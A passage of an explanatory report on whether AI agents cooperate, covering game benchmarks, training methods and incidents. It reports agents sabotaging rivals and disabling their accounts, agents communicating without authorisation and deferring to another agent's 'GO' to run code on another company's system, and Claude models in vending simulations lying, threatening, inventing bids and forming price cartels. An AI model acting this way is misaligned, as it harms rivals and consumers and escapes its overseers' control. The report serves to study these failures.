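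| Behaviour in games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in the weakest-link game | +4.8, +1.9 | +9.1, −3.9 | +15.0, −9.6 |
| Larger withdrawals for team production | −0.8, −2.3 | −14.6, −16.2 | −21.6, −23.2 |
| Taking more from a common pool | −2.2, −6.5 | +82.7, +65.1 | +74.8, +4.3 |
| Taking more when others can punish it | −0.6, +2.0 | −63.2, −52.0 | −57.8, +31.1 |
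| Giving more to one's group in a public goods game | −4.1, −5.2 | +32.1, +15.1 | +0.1, −26.8 |
| Giving more to prevent a shared disaster | 0.0, +0.2 | +1.2, +1.3 | −0.4, −2.3 |

Larger withdrawals in the team production game were the only behavior associated with worse reports on every measure in both analyses. In that game, players withdraw costly resources from a shared pool to contribute to their team, and the team's output depends on its members' contributions multiplied together. The group does best when everyone withdraws 6 units out of a possible 10. Withdrawing more wastes the player's own money as well as the group's resources, so it isn't simply selfish. If a player withdraws nothing, the whole team produces nothing, so that isn't cooperative either. The game may therefore have identified wasteful models, which would also do badly on a shared budget.

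The evidence for the other games is much weaker. More effort in the weakest-link game predicted better reports on all three measures in the main analysis, but lower quality and completeness in the fuller analysis. The very large estimates for the common pool game probably reflect a statistical problem. Its versions with and without punishment are so similar that the analysis may not separate their effects well, and can produce a large positive estimate for one that offsets a large negative estimate for the other.

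The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the thousands of reports, because each model has only one score per game. The researchers estimated six effects from 34 or 41 models while also allowing for differences in ability. They describe the results as associations and don't claim that cooperation caused better reports.

They also tried changing the models' behaviour directly by prompting them to think about what others believed and intended. In the games, this moved models about 4 per cent of the way from selfish play to the best collective outcome. In the scientific teams, it had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

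Games might still be useful for screening out wasteful models, because the games used up to 27 times fewer tokens than the team projects. But every agent in a project had the same goal, so the study didn't test whether games predict how agents treat rivals.

### Games inside high-stakes stories

Cobben and colleagues kept the structure of simple games but made the setting more realistic. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 stories based on six games. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. One copy of a model advises the minister and another advises the rival. The researchers then checked whether the two choices produced the highest total payoff.

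The 15 models achieved this 61 per cent of the time. The table shows the success rates for some of them, in per cent. In a stag hunt, the players do best if both take a risk, but either can choose a safe option with a smaller reward. In a battle of the sexes, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

| Game | Average of 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
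|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 98 | 77 | 59 | 2 |
| Battle of the sexes | 47 | 68 | 37 | 40 | 50 |
| Stag hunt | 57 | 70 | 79 | 31 | 20 |
| Chicken | 77 | 92 | 71 | 91 | 54 |
| Simple coordination | 80 | 91 | 73 | 81 | 88 |
| All games | 61 | 87 | 72 | 63 | 35 |

(The overall figures include 28 stories with no conflict of interest, which nearly every model handled perfectly.)

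Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, did better overall than GPT-5.2. As in ordinary games, then, results in these stories differ between developers and have no simple link with capability.

The rate of cooperation in simple games doesn't carry over to deployed agents, which supports Tilli's criticism about wording. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and gave only the payoffs, models reached the equilibrium, mutual defection, 91 per cent of the time on average. Even adding the payoffs to the stories reduced the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 10.6 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. Abstract payoffs may also have contributed to the near-universal defection in CoopEval when models had no cooperation mechanism.

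Cobben and colleagues also tested mechanisms by describing each one in the stories. With six models, a trusted mediator raised the success rate by 31 percentage points from 62 per cent, while simple contracts raised it by only 3. Contracts had done best in CoopEval, where agents wrote their own and software enforced payments. In the stories based on the game of chicken, contracts increased crashes from 6 to 38 per cent, because models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve. Mediation did well in both studies, but the mediator in the stories recommended an action to each side, so some of the gain may come from models simply following advice.

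These stories are still much simpler than real disputes. Each one describes both options and their consequences, there is only one decision, and the model gives advice instead of acting. Pairing different models lowered the success rate by another 6 points on average, with most of the loss falling on the most cooperative models.

### Agents in shared workspaces

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* gave agents tools and hours to work, with no list of options to choose from. In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Anthropic measured the share of proposed code changes that entered the main program, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. Both measures are necessary because agents can avoid conflicts by never editing each other's files.

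With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 groups proposed 876 and 980 changes, but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a lot of shared work. Giving the agents set roles or a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

Other agents have succeeded with a shared codebase and a clearer goal. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. That is easy to check, while judging a game requires taste, which Anthropic found its models lacked.

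Conflicting goals led to much worse behaviour. In the experiment described earlier, three copies of a model fought over one program. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. Agents sabotaged each other, for example by disabling other agents' accounts and running scripts that repeatedly shut down their programs. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's software would leave it alone.

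Anthropic reports how the runs ended but not how often each type of sabotage occurred. Nearly all the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. More capable models were better at ending the conflict, though they could also do damage faster.

The experiment was inspired by behaviour Anthropic had seen in deployment, so the problem isn't purely artificial. But Anthropic doesn't report how common or serious that behaviour was. In the experiment, the agents had enough control over the shared machine to shut each other out, and nobody resolved their contradictory instructions. A company could avoid much of the trouble by limiting agents' permissions and telling them who else was working on the program.

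The agents fought because they had different instructions, and they often made peace once they realised that their rivals were only following theirs. An ordinary game such as the prisoner's dilemma can't test whether players would discover why their interests conflict, because it gives them each other's payoffs from the start.

### Which findings hold outside games

Richer experiments support the finding that skill at tasks done alone doesn't ensure success in a group. Anthropic had groups of four agents make decisions, such as whom to hire, with the decisive facts split among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. General ability still helped, as it did in most earlier tests of teamwork.

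Agents can also exhaust a shared resource when nobody presents it as a dilemma. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They sent it automated requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Like the fishing agents that emptied their lake, they undermined their own goals as well as everyone else's. This supports the general finding from GovSim, though not its specific survival rates, which depend on the model and the rules.

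The evidence on price collusion is less complete. When Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market with a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny through public listings. But this was still a game, and most evidence from real markets concerns older software. The finding that weaker agents get worse terms has more direct support, because Project Deal used real goods and money.

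There is little evidence outside games that reasoning makes models more selfish. In the fuller analysis by Kumar and colleagues, reports from reasoning versions of models scored only 1.6 points lower for accuracy, and something other than selfishness could have caused the difference. There is even less support for expecting deployed agents to match the exact cooperation rates from games, since removing the story was enough to make mutual defection almost universal.

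## Can cooperation be trained into models?

Small agents can learn to cooperate through ordinary training if they practise with many kinds of partner. There is less evidence on foundation models, and it is less encouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic have traced some misbehaviour to training meant to make their models work with other agents or resist them.

### Why independent learners end up defecting

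Suppose two simple programs learn to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma by trial and error. Each starts with a 50 per cent chance of cooperating in any round, and after each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating earns an average of 1.5 in the current round and defecting earns an average of 3.

Giving up those 1.5 points could still be worthwhile if it made the partner more likely to cooperate in the next round. A partner's cooperation adds 3.5 points to the score of a player who cooperates half the time, so to make up the loss, the partner would have to be about 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. But early in training the partner moves at random, and the difference is zero. Both programs therefore learn to defect more often. The more they defect, the less chance either has to learn that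 a partner might reciprocate. Once both always defect, a program that tries cooperating alone loses a point.

Each program treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. It learns which move earns more against the partner's current strategy, but does not account for how its own moves affect what the partner learns to do next.

### Shaping the other learner

In opponent shaping, a learner takes account of how its behaviour will change what the other one learns. The best-known early method is LOLA, or "learning with opponent-learning awareness", which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two learners' strategies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁ while treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to increase

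V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇V₂(θ₁, θ₂))

Here ∇V₂ is the change in the partner's strategy that would raise the partner's own payoff fastest, and η is the size of the partner's next step in that direction. Because that step depends on θ₁, the learner can look for behaviour that teaches its partner to cooperate. Two LOLA learners tend to learn Tit for Tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and so they cooperate.

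*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in this line of work. Methods like LOLA have to assume how the partner learns, and two LOLA learners each wrongly assume that the other is an ordinary learner. Later methods avoid this assumption by training one agent over a long period in which its partner updates many times, but the designer then has to decide in advance which agent learns quickly and which slowly. Researchers applied both approaches to language models in 2025.

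Unfortunately, the most profitable way to shape an ordinary learner is to extort it, as the player in the earlier example did by repaying cooperation only 40 per cent of the time. The learner will come to cooperate with such a player on bad terms.

Two extortionists who meet can't both get such a deal. Suppose each cooperates 40 per cent of the time after the other has cooperated, and never after the other has defected. Starting from mutual defection, a player who cooperates once loses 1 in that round. In the next round, the other player cooperates with a 40 per cent chance, and the first player gains 4 by defecting if that happens. Allowing for the 10 per cent chance that the game ends first, the expected gain is 1.44, which is more than the 1 lost, so each player benefits from cooperating at least some of the time. If one becomes more willing to reciprocate cooperation, the other gains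 even more from offering it. Meulemans and colleagues identified this route from mutual extortion to cooperation in an earlier paper, but their agents needed the special machinery for shaping.

### Cooperation from varied partners

Weis and colleagues, most of them at Google, asked whether ordinary training could produce the same result. Their agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earned 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 points and the other player lost 1.

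Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program that never learned. Each program had a randomly chosen probability of cooperating in the first round and four more for later rounds, one for each possible result of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves.

The researchers tried two training methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the other, the agent learned to predict whole games, used its predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and shifted towards the moves that seemed to lead to higher rewards. Under both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

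The agents stopped cooperating when Weis and colleagues changed either of two conditions. Agents that trained only with another learning agent ended in mutual defection. So did agents that trained with the full mixture of partners but were told at the start of each game who their partner was, including the exact strategy of any simple program.

A further series of experiments took the process apart:

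1. An agent that trained only against the simple programs learned to recognise a partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. Its network didn't change during the game. It adapted by using the record of earlier rounds, much as a language model adapts to the text in its prompt.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that always looks for the best reply will accept poor terms if they beat the alternative. With the standard method, the extortionist earned about 1.25 points a round, more than mutual cooperation would have given it. That left its victim with at most 0.5.
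3. Two extortionists then played each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during a game, and training reinforced the change from one game to the next.

In the full mixture, every learning agent is open to extortion because it adapts quickly within a game, and it can learn to extort others because it also changes slowly over many games. Partway through training, the agents began their games by trying to extort each other and cooperated more as the game went on.

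This explains why the two altered versions failed. An agent has no need to recognise strategies if it only ever meets one kind of partner or already knows whom it faces. It therefore doesn't learn to adapt to its partner, so its partner can't shape its behaviour.

The second failure complicates the case for giving agents verifiable identities, because knowing who the partner was made these agents less cooperative. However, a real identity record lists an agent's owner and perhaps its past behavior, but not its whole strategy, so a deployed agent would still have to infer a lot about its partner.

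When the agents recognised a partner that wouldn't reciprocate, they mostly defected. They had learned to cooperate with partners that could punish defection, rather than to be kind in general.

### How far these agents are from foundation models

Based on the dimensions Weis and colleagues report, each agent's network has fewer than 100,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. The agents played only one game with two moves. They never had to read a contract, guess what a partner valued or recognize that they were in a dilemma.

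The result might also not hold for more capable models. The game always lasted exactly 100 rounds, and a known last round gives careful reasoners a motive to defect. The researchers think 100 rounds is long enough that their small networks behave as if the game had no end. Larger models can keep track of the rounds, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's games.

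Training was also fragile. When the researchers used the standard method and started with two extortionists, the pair first moved towards cooperation but in some runs later collapsed into mutual defection.

Weis and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic about foundation models, because these already adapt to their context and have trained on varied tasks and behaviour. Several current models do reciprocate, which supports the first reason. The second is weaker, because the experiment depended on varied partners rather than varied text. Those partners changed their replies in response to the agent's moves, and some learned to exploit it. Standard training mostly leaves out such interaction. The study therefore supports both sides of the argument about training. It suggests that developers may not need special algorithms to get cooperation, but its agents defected every time when they trained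 without varied partners.

### Rewarding moral choices

Developers can also change the reward rather than the partners. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned a small Gemma model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral theories.

A utilitarian reward adds up both players' payoffs. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so the model does best by cooperating whatever its partner does. A rule-based reward penalises the model for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. The model could unlearn a selfish strategy this way, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

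As a representative, a model trained with the utilitarian reward would probably keep cooperating with a partner who always defects, earning nothing while the partner earns 5 a round. The rule-based reward lets a model protect itself. But both rewards depend only on the two players, so if the players were rival sellers, either reward would encourage high prices.

Transfer between simple games is also weak evidence about deployment, because models' choices change so much with the wording. Moral judgements can be just as sensitive. The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites newer work by Tennant and colleagues in which four leading models judged the same moral considerations presented in different orders. Reordering them changed between 0 and 22 per cent of the models' judgements, depending on the test. A negotiator could easily manipulate an agent whose sense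 of fairness depends on who speaks first.

### Training a population

The most ambitious proposal is to train many models together. Hu and colleagues give two reasons for this besides the need for varied partners, discussed earlier. First, models could specialise, for instance as planners, executors and critics, while learning to work with the other roles. Second, shared norms and some other things only develop when individuals deal with many others and each one's learning changes the conditions for the rest.

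They haven't tested the proposal, and training several large models at once would be expensive. The results of Weis and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, since half of their agents' partners were programs defined by five random numbers. A developer could mix copies of a model with scripted bargainers, older models and partners that break their word. It's unclear whether such crude variety would be enough for a language model, because random sentences wouldn't cover the possibilities in a negotiation, even though random strategies cover a two-move game fairly well.

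A population can also settle on bad norms. If every member benefits from keeping prices high, training them together will make them better at doing so.

### What subagent training teaches

Anderson writes that public information about the leading companies shows only subagent training. He also reports that OpenAI links this training to the way its agents deferred to one another in the July 2026 attack.

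In its own accounts, OpenAI makes only the narrower claim that such training led agents to improvise ways of communicating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents' readiness to adopt each other's goals as a separate problem and doesn't attribute it to subagent training. Anderson also draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August, which may be the source of the stronger claim.

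OpenAI's technical report explains how the communication developed. In some training tasks without the official collaboration tool, agents left notes in shared systems, often as a memory aid for themselves. Other agents found the notes, realised that they were not alone and began using the same system to collaborate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

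Good evidence also suggests that some agents deferred to others, whatever the cause. One agent stopped because it thought running code on another company's system would be unauthorised, but it carried on after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Not all of them deferred, as others refused to take part.

It's less clear why agents would give up their own scores for the group. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI rewarded agents for their team's total score. In that case, an agent with a hopeless task would have learned to help the others. The post points out that OpenAI had used shared rewards before, including for agents that played the video game Dota 2. A commenter offers a simpler explanation. If training rewards subagents whenever the orchestrator succeeds, they may just learn to follow instructions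 they find in their surroundings, including instructions from strangers.

The two explanations predict different behavior. Agents that had learned to value the team's score should sacrifice more when the group stands to gain more, while agents that had learned to follow instructions should sacrifice more under pressure. METR's investigation contains examples of both. In its accounts, OpenAI confirms that it trains models to communicate but doesn't describe how it divides the reward, so both explanations are little more than guesses.

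### Claude's vending business

Anthropic has experience with the opposite kind of training. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, several AI agents run competing vending machines at the same location. Futurism reports that this leads to price wars. Each agent has instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

Claude's misconduct there included lies, threats and illegal cartels. Anthropic partly blamed this on training Claude in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. It gave this training to Opus 4.7 but not to Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the misconduct then disappeared.

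Andon Labs' tests support only part of that. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model had dropped much of the deception but still joined cartels. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that price coordination was a legitimate strategy, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also frequently threatened to start a price war if rivals undercut the agreed price.

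The blogger Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model got worse at resisting malicious instructions and handling adversarial situations, probably because Anthropic had removed training on them.

The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model, Fable 5, again used deceptive tactics, such as telling a supplier about a cheaper quote that didn't exist. It was the only model to start price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 then set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

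Anthropic may have brought back some of the old training, or something else about making stronger models may have had the same effect. Comparing releases can't settle this, because a company changes many things between models. A better test would be to train two copies of one model, varying only the suspected part of the training. Still, Anthropic's finding about Opus 4.7 is some of the best evidence that training for one kind of encounter can change how a leading model treats everyone it deals with.

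### What different rewards encourage

The reward scheme can change the game an agent is learning to play. The table shows one agent's reward in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma under three schemes.

| Reward | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Only this agent cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Team's average payoff | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Own payoff minus the other's | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

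With a team reward, cooperating is always better and the dilemma disappears. That suits agents with one owner, but it gives them no practice at dealing with partners whose interests differ. Anderson warns that a team reward may encourage deference and collusion. If developers also limit how much agents can write, the agents may develop terse messages that are hard for people to monitor.

A reward for beating the other agent removes the common interest instead. Mutual cooperation is now worth no more than mutual defection, and defecting always gains 5. Competition for profit is less extreme because sellers can also gain together, which is why the vending agents formed cartels as well as cheating each other. Anderson expects competitive training to encourage exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents. It may also make agents harder to correct, because an agent that has learned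 to resist its rivals' influence may also resist its owner's attempts to change its goal.

Developers can mix the first two schemes. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents had a setting called "team spirit" that ranged from 0, where each agent received its own reward, to 1, where each received the team's average reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the setting would have to be above 0.8 for cooperating to be the better choice whatever the partner did.

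Another option is to give each agent credit for its own contribution to a shared result. This discourages idleness if the grader judges contributions correctly, but it can also punish sharing. Suppose an agent has found a method that would earn it 10 if it finished the job alone. Sharing the method could raise the team's reward to 16, but a partner who did half the work would get half the credit, leaving the agent with 8. The agent therefore does better by keeping the method to itself. Anderson expects such schemes to encourage agents to exaggerate their contributions, hide their work from colleagues and free-ride where the grader can't see. Adding another AI grader to catch this may just teach agents to hide this behavior better.

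OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. That addresses the failure in July, but Anthropic's attempt to make Claude resist hostile agents shows how such training can go wrong. Training a model with a mixture of honest teammates, rivals and impostors would at least require it to tell them apart, which pure teamwork or pure competition doesn't. The agents trained by Weis and colleagues learned to make that kind of distinction and used it to exploit partners that couldn't retaliate. A developer who wants a model to treat weak partners decently would have to reward that separately.
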